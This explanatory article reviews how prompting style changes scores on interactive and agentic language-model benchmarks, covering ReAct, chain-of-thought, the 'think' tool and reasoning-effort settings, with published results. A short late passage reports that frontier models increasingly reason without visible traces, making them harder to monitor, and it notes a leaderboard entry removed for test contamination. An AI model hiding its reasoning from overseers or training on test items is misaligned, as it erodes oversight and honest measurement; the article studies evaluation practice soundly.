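# How Prompting Style Changes Scores on Agentic and Interactive Language Model Benchmarks

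## How an interactive benchmark turns a model's text into a score

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. The simplest kind scores a single reply to each question. In an interactive benchmark, the situation changes as the model acts. The model writes a command, sees what the command did, and writes another. An interactive benchmark is agentic when the model uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line, to pursue a goal. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) brought together eight early examples, including ones in which the model operates a Linux machine, queries a database, shops on a simulated website or does chores in a simulated house.

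In an interactive benchmark, the model writes text and software turns that text into an action, such as a key press or a chess move. The score therefore depends both on whether the model chose good actions and on whether it wrote them in a form the software could read. Prompting style can affect either one. It covers whether the evaluator asks the model to reason first, what form its actions must take, and what examples it sees.

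### The turn loop

The software around the model is the harness. It calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, in the short definition from Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe its work in more detail. Most of that work repeats on every turn, a turn being one reply by the model and the environment's response to it:

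1. The harness builds a prompt from the task description, the standing instructions, the list of available tools and the record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a reply.
3. The parser, the part of the harness that extracts an action or answer from the model's text, sorts the reply into a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string.
4. If the parser finds an action, the harness runs it in the environment (the game, website or computer on which the test takes place). The environment returns an observation, such as a new board position or an error message.
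5. The harness adds the reply and the observation to the record, compresses the record if it has grown too long, and builds the next prompt.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes this record as a sequence. At the third turn, the model works from the context c₃ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃), where each o is an observation and each a is one of the model's earlier actions. Zhang and colleagues add that the model sees only the part of the record that the harness includes. The model has no memory between calls, so it can't use an observation that the harness drops.

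An episode is one complete attempt at one task, from first prompt to final score. It ends when the model finishes the task, when it reaches a limit on turns or text length, or when the harness stops accepting its replies (Liu and colleagues sort the endings into five types). The scoring code then usually inspects the environment and ignores the model's own account of what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that may say it has booked a flight but is scored on whether a reservation exists in the database. The benchmark's score is an average over many episodes, often with several attempts per task, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

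### One chess move under two prompts

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) is a minimal example of the loop. Models play Black against an opponent that picks its moves at random, and the better ones go on to play a chess engine. The harness opens a new conversation for each move. The prompt describes the model as a professional chess player and offers three commands: `get_current_board`, `get_legal_moves`, and `make_move` followed by a move. Moves are written in the notation chess engines use, with the starting square followed by the destination, so `e7e5` moves the piece on e7 to e5. The prompt ends with "Respond with the action."

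That last line is direct-answer prompting, which asks for the action with no written reasoning before it. In the sample conversation that Kolasani and colleagues print, the model first replies `get_current_board` and receives a diagram, then replies `get_legal_moves` and receives a list. When it replies `make_move e7e5`, the harness moves the pawn and passes play to White. This one chess move takes three turns, and on each turn the parser only has to match a short string.

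Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before its answer or action. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term, using prompts that contained worked examples. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first states that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is 11. Models that saw chain-of-thought examples then wrote out their own steps for new problems.

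An evaluator could turn the chess prompt into a chain-of-thought prompt by changing its last line to ask the model to think through the position and then put its action on a separate line. If White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, the model might write that White is claiming the centre and that moving its own king's pawn would contest it and free a bishop. Its last line would then be `make_move e7e5`, the same command the environment received before.

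When a model writes out its reasoning before its move, the reasoning can influence the move, because the model produces each word on the basis of the words before it. The parser must also find the command inside a paragraph, which is harder than reading a command on its own. If the reasoning mentions `get_legal_moves` in passing, a poorly written parser may run that instead of the intended command.

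A ReAct model reasons throughout the episode, alternating written thoughts with actions and observations. In a game, for example, it might write that knowing the legal moves would help, run the command that fetches them, receive the list, write a thought about it, and then move. Yao and colleagues define a thought as an extra kind of action that doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It only adds text to the context for later turns. The paper compares ReAct with an "act-only" prompt, which is direct-answer prompting applied on every turn. In the chain-of-thought prompts of Wei and colleagues, the model reasons once, from the information it already has, whereas a ReAct model can revise its plan after an unexpected observation.

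A direct-answer prompt restricts only the visible reply. Reasoning models are trained to reason in a separate space before replying, so they may still reason at length and then send a single line.

Now suppose the model answers White's opening with "I'll mirror White and play 1...e5." Any chess player would recognise this as the same pawn moving to the same square, written in the notation that chess books use. But the reply contains no command name, so it is a format failure, meaning a reply from which the parser cannot extract any action. The harness sends back a correction that lists the accepted forms, and after three failed attempts at the same turn, it records the game as a loss.

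The headline score treats that loss like any other. Kolasani and colleagues compute it as

Win/Loss = ½ × (wins − losses) / games + ½

so a model that wins 15 games out of 30 and forfeits the other 15 through unreadable replies gets 50%. A model that wins 15 and suffers checkmate in 15 gets 50% too. The researchers also log the reason for each loss, which is the only way to tell the two apart afterwards.

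### Capability and measured capability

A model's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, while its measured capability is the score it gets under one particular set-up. The "1...e5" reply lowers the model's measured capability but is very weak evidence about its capability.

Multiple-choice tests show that a model can know some answers before it can give them in the required format. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, tracks a seven-billion-parameter model's scores during training on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. One version of the test labels the possible answers and asks for a letter. The other omits the letters and checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Early in training, the model's scores on the second version already showed that it had learned something, but it scored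 at chance on the first, so an evaluator using only the letter version would have concluded that it knew nothing. The model began to learn the letter format only after about 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. Late in training, the letter version gave the higher scores, so neither format is neutral.

NAAIMES is an international network that grew out of the government AI safety institutes. Its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same point in general terms: a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. Elicitation is the work of finding better prompts and tools.

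How generous "suitable conditions" should be is open to dispute. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a capability as present only if average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also looks for a stable pattern across conditions, and warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed item, since the failure may come from a problem in reading the answer. A model that plays well under one exact wording and badly under every other would fail the stricter test but pass the looser one. The looser definition is more useful for studying prompts because it allows for a skill that a given prompt does not bring out. However, it makes the absence of a capability hard to establish, because capability cannot be observed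 directly and a model that fails under ten prompts might still succeed under an eleventh.

### The same prompt for two models

The distinction matters most when someone compares models. Suppose models A and B play chess under identical prompts. A's developer trained it on thousands of conversations with commands in the style of `make_move e7e5`, and B's developer used some other format. If A scores higher, part of the gap may come from better chess and part from familiarity with the format, and we can't tell how much comes from each using the two scores alone. Familiarity with the format is a confound, meaning a factor that differs between the models and could produce the difference in scores by itself.

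Suppose models A and B both choose a sound move 80% of the time, but the parser can read all of A's replies and only 90% of B's. On first attempts, A then plays a sound move 80% of the time and B only 72%, even though they choose moves equally well. If B chose sound moves 85% of the time, it would be the better player but would still trail A, at 76.5%. Giving both models the same prompt doesn't fix this, because the prompt is familiar to only one of them.

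*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that before psychologists credit an animal with a skill, they consider its earlier training and its familiarity with the apparatus, and rule out other ways it could have solved the task. Similarly, NAAIMES warns that language models trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar material. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a related result, that agents trained under a minimal harness performed much worse when their tools changed.

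Still, a gap can be real even when there is a possible confound. *How2Everything* (2026) tests models on writing step-by-step procedures. It checked whether gains from further training came only from learning the expected format, and found evidence that format could not account for them.

### Why interaction makes the problem worse

Single-question tests have these problems too, as the multiple-choice case shows, but an interactive test has many more replies to parse. Tasks in AgentBench average from 5 turns for database queries and web shopping to 35 for household chores. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are unreadable and a single one ends the episode. On a test with one reply per question, that lowers the score by about one point. If the failures occur at random, about 95% of 5-turn episodes avoid one, but only about 70% of 35-turn episodes do. Real harnesses are often less strict and real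 failures tend to cluster, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for a particular benchmark.

Errors also carry forward in an interactive test because each turn starts from where the last one ended, whereas a wrong answer on an exam doesn't change the next question. Mistakes can, as Anthropic puts it, "propagate and compound." A deleted database row stays deleted, and a queen lost on move ten is missing for the rest of the game. The effect is strongest in multi-stage evaluations, where a model can reach or solve later stages only if it succeeds at earlier ones. A format failure in the first stage can therefore produce a zero in the second, even if the model would have done well on it.

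The model's replies also become part of its later prompts, so a reply the benchmark cannot parse may stay there for the rest of the episode, along with the resulting error message. Yao and colleagues show a household game in which the model failed to pick up from the context that the pepper shaker it needed was not in the sink, and kept issuing impossible actions.

The chess benchmark limits this feedback by starting a new conversation for each move, although the board still reflects every earlier mistake. Kolasani and colleagues chose that design partly because, in early trials, a list of past moves lengthened the prompt and made some models worse at following instructions. When they later gave the list to two reasoning models, for 30 games each, scores rose from 61.7% to 75.0% for Grok 3 Mini and from 73.3% to 76.7% for o4-mini. The o4-mini gain is equivalent to one loss becoming a win.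 Including a move history can evidently help or hurt, depending on the model and on what the harness keeps.

### The evaluator's four choices

The people who build the harness make a decision at every step of the loop, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat an agent's score as the result of both the model and the harness. Four of those decisions, which Kolasani and colleagues made in a few lines of text and code, concern how the model must reply and what happens when it does not comply.

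The prompt instructs the model to respond with only the action. The action is a typed command with the move in engine notation, though the benchmark could have used structured tool calls or accepted the notation of chess books. After an error, the model receives a correction message, and it has at most three attempts. The prompt contains one sample command, `make_move e2e4`, and no demonstration of a whole turn. By contrast, Yao and colleagues gave their models between one and six complete demonstrations, with the thoughts, actions and observations written out.

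## Deciding whether to ask for written reasoning before each action

An evaluator first has to decide whether to ask the model for written reasoning or only for an action. Chain-of-thought prompting makes models better at arithmetic word problems, but asking for reasoning has much less consistent results in interactive tests. In published comparisons on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct scored anywhere from 26 percentage points higher to 43 points lower than acting alone.

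### How a written thought can change the next action

A model writes its reply word by word, so reasoning can affect an action only if it comes before that action, although reasoning written afterward could still influence later turns. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which models cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game, uses a reply format that puts free text in one block and the action in a second block after it.

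Suppose the goal in a household game is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. A useful first thought breaks this into finding the bottle, taking it and placing it, and lists where people tend to keep spray bottles. Later thoughts note which steps are done. Without these notes, the model has to work out its progress from a long list of commands and observations before each action. Thoughts can also connect an observation to the goal. When Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on a shopping site, the model wrote that an ottoman's size and colour options seemed to suit a request for a space-saving bench.

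Written reasoning lengthens the input, because the model usually processes each thought again on every later turn. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) puts the total for 134 household tasks at about 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens. The model may also build on a mistaken thought. Yao and colleagues saw models get stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. In a hand-checked sample of failed question-answering episodes, faulty reasoning, including this repetition, accounted for 47% of the failures under ReAct and 16% under chain-of-thought prompting without actions.

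Reasoning also gives the model more chances to break the required format, for example by putting a thought and a command on one line. And if the prompt teaches reasoning through worked examples, the model has to imitate both the reasoning and the actions, which some models can't do. With the two smaller versions of Google's PaLM model, which had 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worst of the four prompting methods that Yao and colleagues tried on question answering, but it did best after they trained the same models on 3,000 successful episodes. Familiarity can therefore matter for reasoning prompts as well as for command formats.

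### The original ReAct results

ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects in one place. The model types commands like `go to coffeetable 1` in a house that can have more than 50 locations. Yao and colleagues wrote three demonstrations for each task type and combined them into six prompts. Each prompt gave the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, two complete demonstrations of the type of task it was about to attempt. The act-only prompts used the same demonstrations with the thoughts deleted. Yao and colleagues tested the model on 134 games.

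The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, and the best act-only prompt solved 45%. Later work usually quotes these figures, but they compare only the best of six prompts on each side. ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst prompt scored 48%. Across the six matched pairs, ReAct's relative gain ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%, which implies an act-only average of roughly 35%. The typical gain was therefore a little over 20 points, which is still large, and ReAct scored higher in every pair.

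On WebShop, a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, the model has to buy an item that meets a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The model bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 requests with the ReAct prompt and 30.1% with the act-only prompt.

As a control, Yao and colleagues also rewrote the household demonstrations so that each thought only described the current state and what remained to be done, leaving out the planning and the guesses about where objects might be. The average fell from 57% to 48%, so the content of the thoughts mattered for this model.

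In both environments, the model chose when to think, and the demonstrations contained thoughts only at important moments. The results are evidence for occasional thoughts at well-chosen points. They don't show that thinking before every action is better, although many later prompts require it.

### Customer service and the "think" tool

*τ-bench*, which the company Sierra released in 2024, tests a model as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, with a second model playing the customer. The agent has to follow a long written policy while using tools to look up and change database records. In the comparison of methods published with the benchmark, native function calling beat text formats, and ReAct beat acting without thoughts. Giving the function-calling agent an extra "think" function did not help.

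The airline results are less favourable to ReAct. On the benchmark's leaderboard, GPT-4o solves 42.0% of the airline tasks with function calling, 36.5% with actions written as text without reasoning (acting alone), and 32.5% with ReAct. The benchmark also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the proportion of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all of k attempts. ReAct scores higher than acting alone on this measure, with 23.3% against 21.7% for two attempts and 16.0% against 14.0% for four. But there are only 50 airline tasks, so a gap of four points amounts to two tasks, and none of these differences is strong evidence that either ReAct or acting alone is better.

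A year later, the "think" function looked far more useful. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) reports a test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same benchmark. Like a thought in ReAct, a call to this tool only adds text to the record, letting the model write between tool calls. One condition added an "optimized prompt" that explained how to use the tool and gave two worked examples. Another used extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning before it replies. The airline results were as follows.

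| Set-up | Success on one attempt | Success on all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| "Think" tool | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| "Think" tool and optimized prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% |

These figures come from Anthropic's table. The accompanying text instead reports 57.0% for the tool with the optimized prompt and 37.0% for the baseline, without explaining the difference. The tool and prompt together produce a large gain with either set of figures, 25 points or 20. The choice of baseline matters more for the tool alone, which gains 7.2 points over the baseline in the table but only 3.4 over the one in the text. The tool alone also did not improve consistency over five attempts. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%.

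Most of the airline gain came with the optimized prompt, which encouraged thinking but also included instructions to list the rules that apply to a request and check the planned action against them. Its worked examples listed baggage allowances for each class of customer, the resulting fees, and limits on how many gift cards and certificates a customer may use. A model might benefit from these reminders even if it had nowhere to write its thoughts.

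Anthropic didn't test the optimized prompt without the tool, so the two effects can't be separated. In the table, the tool adds 7.2 points without the prompt, and the prompt adds 18.0 points when the tool is present. A score of about 51% in the missing condition would have meant that the prompt was worth 18 points with or without the tool, while a score of 33% would have meant that it worked only by making the model use the tool well. The results fit either reading, though Anthropic favours something like the second, suggesting that the model benefited from examples of how to think about a complex policy.

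The airline tasks are also poorly suited to settling this. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a benchmark page from Princeton University, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. An agent that reasons more carefully about the rules might score worse on such tasks.

Anthropic also added a version of the tool to its set-up for SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and measured an average improvement of 1.6%. Anthropic now recommends extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases.

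### Taking the ReAct prompt apart

Bhambri and colleagues returned to ALFWorld and WebShop to test which parts of a ReAct prompt account for its performance. They kept the original set-up, with two demonstrations in each prompt, and changed one feature at a time. Because Google had retired PaLM, they used newer models. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on all of ALFWorld's 134 household games, and the more expensive GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60, ten of each type.

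In one group of variants, the researchers collected the thoughts into a single plan at the start of the demonstration instead of spreading them throughout, which they call the chain-of-thought variant. In a second group, they changed the content of the thoughts. For the placebo variant, they replaced every thought with a stock phrase that gave no information about the task, such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." Models copied the pattern in the demonstrations, so a model given placebo thoughts wrote placebo thoughts. In the remaining variants, the researchers changed how closely the demonstrations resembled the task, for example by taking one or both from a different task type.

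The table gives the share of household games that each model solved under five of the prompts.

| Model | Games | Actions only | ReAct | Plan at the start | Placebo thoughts | ReAct, both examples from another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44.0% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4-0314 | 60 | not reported | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
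| GPT-4-0613 | 60 | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

The rows for GPT-4-0613 and Claude 3 Opus are the most troubling for anyone comparing models. GPT-4-0613 leads by 27 points with actions only, but Claude 3 Opus leads by 30 with ReAct. An evaluator who tested both models with only one of these styles would have been confident about which model was better, yet the other style would have reversed the ranking.

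Not all of the differences in the table are meaningful. If we treat each cell as an independent sample, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4-0613's loss under ReAct runs from about 27 to 59 points, so the loss is real in this set-up. The interval for Claude 3 Opus runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 31. The two GPT-3.5 models moved by under seven points in opposite directions, which could easily be chance. (The intervals that Bhambri and colleagues print match a sample of 100 games in every cell, which makes them too narrow for the models that played 60.)

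Even GPT-4-0613's loss seems to come at least partly from the particular demonstrations rather than the thoughts. Its ReAct score doubled, from 26.7% to 53.3%, when the demonstrations showed the agent going straight to the right object instead of searching the house for it. A better-written ReAct prompt might have closed much of the gap.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. The evidence on position is fairly good, because four of the five models did better with a single plan at the start than with thoughts spread through the episode. This makes sense in ALFWorld, where an early plan doesn't go out of date because only the model's actions change the house. The researchers note that planning only at the start would not suit an environment that changes by itself.

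Their evidence on content is more mixed. Placebo thoughts did at least as well as real ones for GPT-3.5-Turbo and both versions of GPT-4. But GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 50.7% to 41.0%, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30.0%, too large a drop to be chance. Of the two, Claude 3 Opus had also gained more from ReAct. Plausibly, placebo thoughts lower scores only for models that make good use of real ones.

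The similarity of the examples to the task had the largest and most consistent effect. When both examples came from a different task type, every model's success rate fell below 10%, even though all the types use the same house and mostly the same commands. Replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6% but left GPT-3.5-Instruct's almost unchanged. In a further test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere but the task required doing so with two.

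This is strong evidence that these models were copying a routine, but weaker evidence against asking for thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues report no act-only prompt with mismatched examples, and scores under one might have collapsed in the same way. With the plan moved to the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo still dropped from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type.

The WebShop results add little evidence because every model scored 8% or less under every prompt, far below the 40% that PaLM had reached, and differences between scores this low are hard to interpret. GPT-4-0613, for example, scored 8% with actions only and 4% with ReAct, a difference of two purchases out of 50.

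GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every prompt because it put justifications before its commands, and the parser could not read its output. It did this even under the act-only prompt, which did not ask for reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues held it to the same strict format as the other models and left it out of their main table.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to learn the task from two demonstrations. Researchers now often write such prompts differently. The ALFWorld template in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), for example, has no demonstrations, so a model can't fail by copying the wrong one. It lists the actions possible at the current step and instructs the model to reason step by step and choose one of them. The study by Bhambri and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that thoughts help, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much they help or hurt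 a current model.

Its warning about examples still applies wherever evaluators use them. *DICE* (2025) raised ReAct's success on ALFWorld from 57.5% to 67.9% by selecting examples dynamically instead of using a fixed set. In December 2025, Princeton's HAL team removed a set of agent results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's file of demonstrations contained tasks from the test.

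### Later tests

More recently, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested the placebo idea again under tighter control and got a different result. They built a small file system in which some log files are locked and the model must archive only the unlocked ones. From time to time, a background job flips a file's lock and names the file, but doesn't report whether it is now locked. The full history stays in the prompt, so the model can always work out whether a file is locked from its starting state and the later announcements.

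Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are open models that can reason in a thought block or answer directly. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decision points for each model and changed only the text before the command. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of attempts with no reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length gave a rate of 47%. An accurate table of every file's state reduced the rate only to 32%, which suggests that the model needed to work out what the state implied for its next command. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history in which the file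 was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning.

Placebo thoughts did no harm to GPT-4 but failed completely here. The lock task requires a fresh calculation after each change, whereas a model can complete many household chores with a memorised routine. The Qwen models had also learned to reason in training, and Mouseli and Moayedi switched that reasoning on and off directly, while the older models were imitating thoughts from a prompt. We can't tell which of these differences explains the contrast.

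The lock experiment also tested whether keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt matters. In episodes of eight turns, deleting it made almost no difference as long as Qwen3-8B reasoned afresh each turn. Over sixteen turns, keeping it reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. Once the model had stopped reasoning, however, outdated notes led to more errors. In 75 cases where a note correctly said that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B moved the file 10 times without the note and 31 times with it. Evaluators who ask for reasoning therefore also choose how long to keep it in the prompt.

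Other comparisons suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus in simulated physical environments, asking them to think before each action. The models did better on tasks that needed complex reasoning and long-term planning, but significantly worse on navigation and precise alignment. The paper offers a possible explanation, which is that excessive reasoning interferes with simple movements.

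*SkillGen* (2025) found a small gain from written reasoning in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. With a limit of 20 actions, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.4% of tasks under its ReAct prompt and 40.2% under its actions-only prompt. The ReAct version used twice as many model calls because it made a separate call for each thought.

*TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison in games so far. It converted 23 Atari games into text and tested three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3.1-8B). The basic prompt asked for an action alone, while a chain-of-thought prompt asked for a "thought process" and then an action. A third prompt added reflection, in which the model wrote a critique of its own play at the end of each episode and was given up to three of these critiques at the start of the next.

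Neither addition helped reliably, and the effect varied widely with the model and the game. Giving the model a manual or a demonstration by a skilled player helped much more dependably, improving scores by over 100% on average. But those scores were very low to begin with, and the models stayed below 10% of human performance in more than 90% of the scenarios.

Li and colleagues designed the benchmark for games of up to 100,000 steps but stopped at 1,000 to save money, so the results don't show how reasoning affects longer games. The results also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the chain-of-thought prompt included worked examples and, where space allowed, a memory of recent moves, while the basic prompt had neither. A model could gain from the memory and lose from the longer prompt, and the score would show only the net effect.

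### When to ask for reasoning, and what to compare it with

The case for asking for written reasoning is strongest when the model must combine facts from several turns, follow a long policy, or carry out a plan with several stages. It is weaker when the right action follows directly from the latest observation, as in simple navigation, or when the prompt has to teach the reasoning through examples that don't closely match the test. For a reasoning model, written reasoning may only repeat what the model already does before it replies.

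To measure what a model can do, an evaluator should try prompts with and without written reasoning on practice tasks that don't count towards the score, then use the style that works better for that model. Finding out why one style did better requires testing more conditions. Each comparison below changes one thing.

| Conditions to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Same examples with and without the thoughts | The overall effect of asking for reasoning |
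| Real thoughts and placebo thoughts of equal length | Whether the content matters, beyond the extra text |
| Thoughts throughout and one plan at the start | Whether the model needs to reason again after new observations |
| Extra advice in the prompt, with and without a place to think | Whether the gain comes from the advice or from the thinking |
| Matched and mismatched examples, under both styles | Whether reasoning makes the model more or less dependent on the examples |
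| Earlier thoughts kept and deleted | Whether old reasoning serves as memory or misleads the model |

The limit on actions should be the same in every condition, and thoughts should not count towards it. Otherwise, a model that thinks before each action gets half as many chances to act. The parser should accept a command in the same form whether or not reasoning comes before it, and the evaluator should count unreadable replies separately, so that a model like GPT-4o doesn't score zero because it included an explanation. Recording how many tokens each condition used also helps, because a prompt that gains three points by doubling the number of calls may be no better than a second attempt with the prompt that uses fewer calls.

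If the budget covers only two conditions, the most useful choice is to run the first pair in the table on every model in the comparison. That pair would have been enough to show that the ranking of GPT-4-0613 and Claude 3 Opus depended on the prompt.

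## Setting up reasoning models, which think without being asked

Prompts with and without written reasoning are easiest to compare when a model can reason only in its reply. A reasoning model may write several thousand tokens in a separate trace before giving a one-line reply, and an instruction to answer directly may have no effect on that trace.

Reasoning effort settings control the trace more directly. Depending on the model, the evaluator can choose a level such as low or high, set a token limit, or turn reasoning off. Some controls are loose. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews vendors' documentation, describes an Anthropic effort setting that lets the model decide when and how much to think on each request. Evaluators therefore must specify both what the model may write in its reply and how much it may reason beforehand.

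### What an instruction to answer directly removes

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton business school study, tested the two instructions on both kinds of model. It used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt read "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The other read "Think step by step." Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

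Step-by-step prompting generally raised average accuracy for the five non-reasoning models, with gains from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini (not statistically significant) to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It made little difference for the three reasoning models, raising accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and lowering it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This is probably because the reasoning models were still reasoning under both prompts, as their response times suggest. Step-by-step prompting added 10 to 20 seconds to their replies, an increase of 20% to 80%. If 10 seconds was at most an 80% increase, the "direct" replies already took more than 12 seconds, much longer than a model needs to write a single letter.

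The step-by-step prompt also made Gemini 2.5 Flash less consistent, which the average scores didn't show. The share of questions it answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 13.1%. This could matter a good deal in an interactive test, where an episode may need dozens of sound replies in a row. But the Wharton study is single-turn, so it can't show how such errors would add up, or whether reasoning helps a model respond to the result of its last action.

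*Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) comes closer to an interactive benchmark because the model has to produce an action. Some people play the game on the chat service Discord by typing commands to a bot, such as `!cast psychic -t ba1`, which casts a spell at a target called BA1. The experiment used 4,071 situations from recorded games and asked two models for the next command. Both came from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but one was an ordinary instruction-following model and the other a reasoning model.

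The researchers checked whether each command used an attack or spell the character had and a target that was present. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the share of valid commands rose from 87% to 92% for the instruction-following model and from 72% to 74% for the reasoning model. Given the number of situations tested, the first gain is far too large to be chance, while the second is borderline. The printed prompts also differ in a short explanation of one example, so removing the instruction may not be the only cause. Better guidance about available attacks, spells and targets had a much larger effect, earlier raising the share from 55% to 87% for the first model and from 45% to 72% for the second.

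Reasoning can go wrong by giving an irrelevant example more influence over the action, as it did in the reasoning model's trace. The first prompt contained a single example, an attack with a longbow. Given a witch with a long list of spells, the model considered casting one, noted that the example was an attack, and chose her dagger instead.

A valid command may still be a poor move, and neither model received the results of its commands, because each command was a response to a separate recorded situation. Delafuente and colleagues expected the reasoning model to keep reasoning without the instruction, so its two-point change doesn't measure the effect of turning reasoning off.

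### What a score without reasoning measures

To remove the reasoning trace entirely, an evaluator can turn reasoning off, if the model allows it, or write the start of the model's reply. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the second method, starting the reply with the tag that introduces an action so that the model had to continue with the action itself. The paper compared these direct actions with those the same model chose after reasoning, in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use.

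The researchers repeated the comparison while training models to reason before acting. Actions chosen after reasoning stayed better than direct actions, but both improved at about the same rate, so the gap stayed roughly constant. This was true both when the models attempted whole household tasks they had not trained on and when GPT-5.4 judged the two actions in the same situation.

When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text that supported a different action, more heavily trained versions also more often kept the action they would have chosen without reasoning. A likely reason is that an agent's prompt already contains the task, the history and the latest observation, which may largely determine the next step. In three question-answering tests with short prompts, answers given with and without reasoning did not agree more often as training progressed.

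Training on reasoning can raise a model's direct-answer score, so the score isn't a fixed baseline for what the model could do before it learned to reason. Two models may also differ in how much of that training carries over to their direct actions. Liu, Wang and colleagues call the direct action a behavioural proxy because it shows how much of a decision the model can recover from the prompt, but not the model's internal computation.

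This limitation matters more as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

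A direct-answer score now measures different things depending on how the evaluator obtained it. If the prompt asks for only an action but reasoning effort stays at its normal level, the score measures performance without visible reasoning in the reply. If the reasoning trace is turned off, the score measures how well the model acts without writing anything first. Neither score establishes that the model didn't reason. A small gap between scores with and without the trace could mean that the task needs little reasoning, or that the model can do the necessary reasoning without writing it down.

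### What happens when effort goes up

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They compared a lower and a higher effort setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

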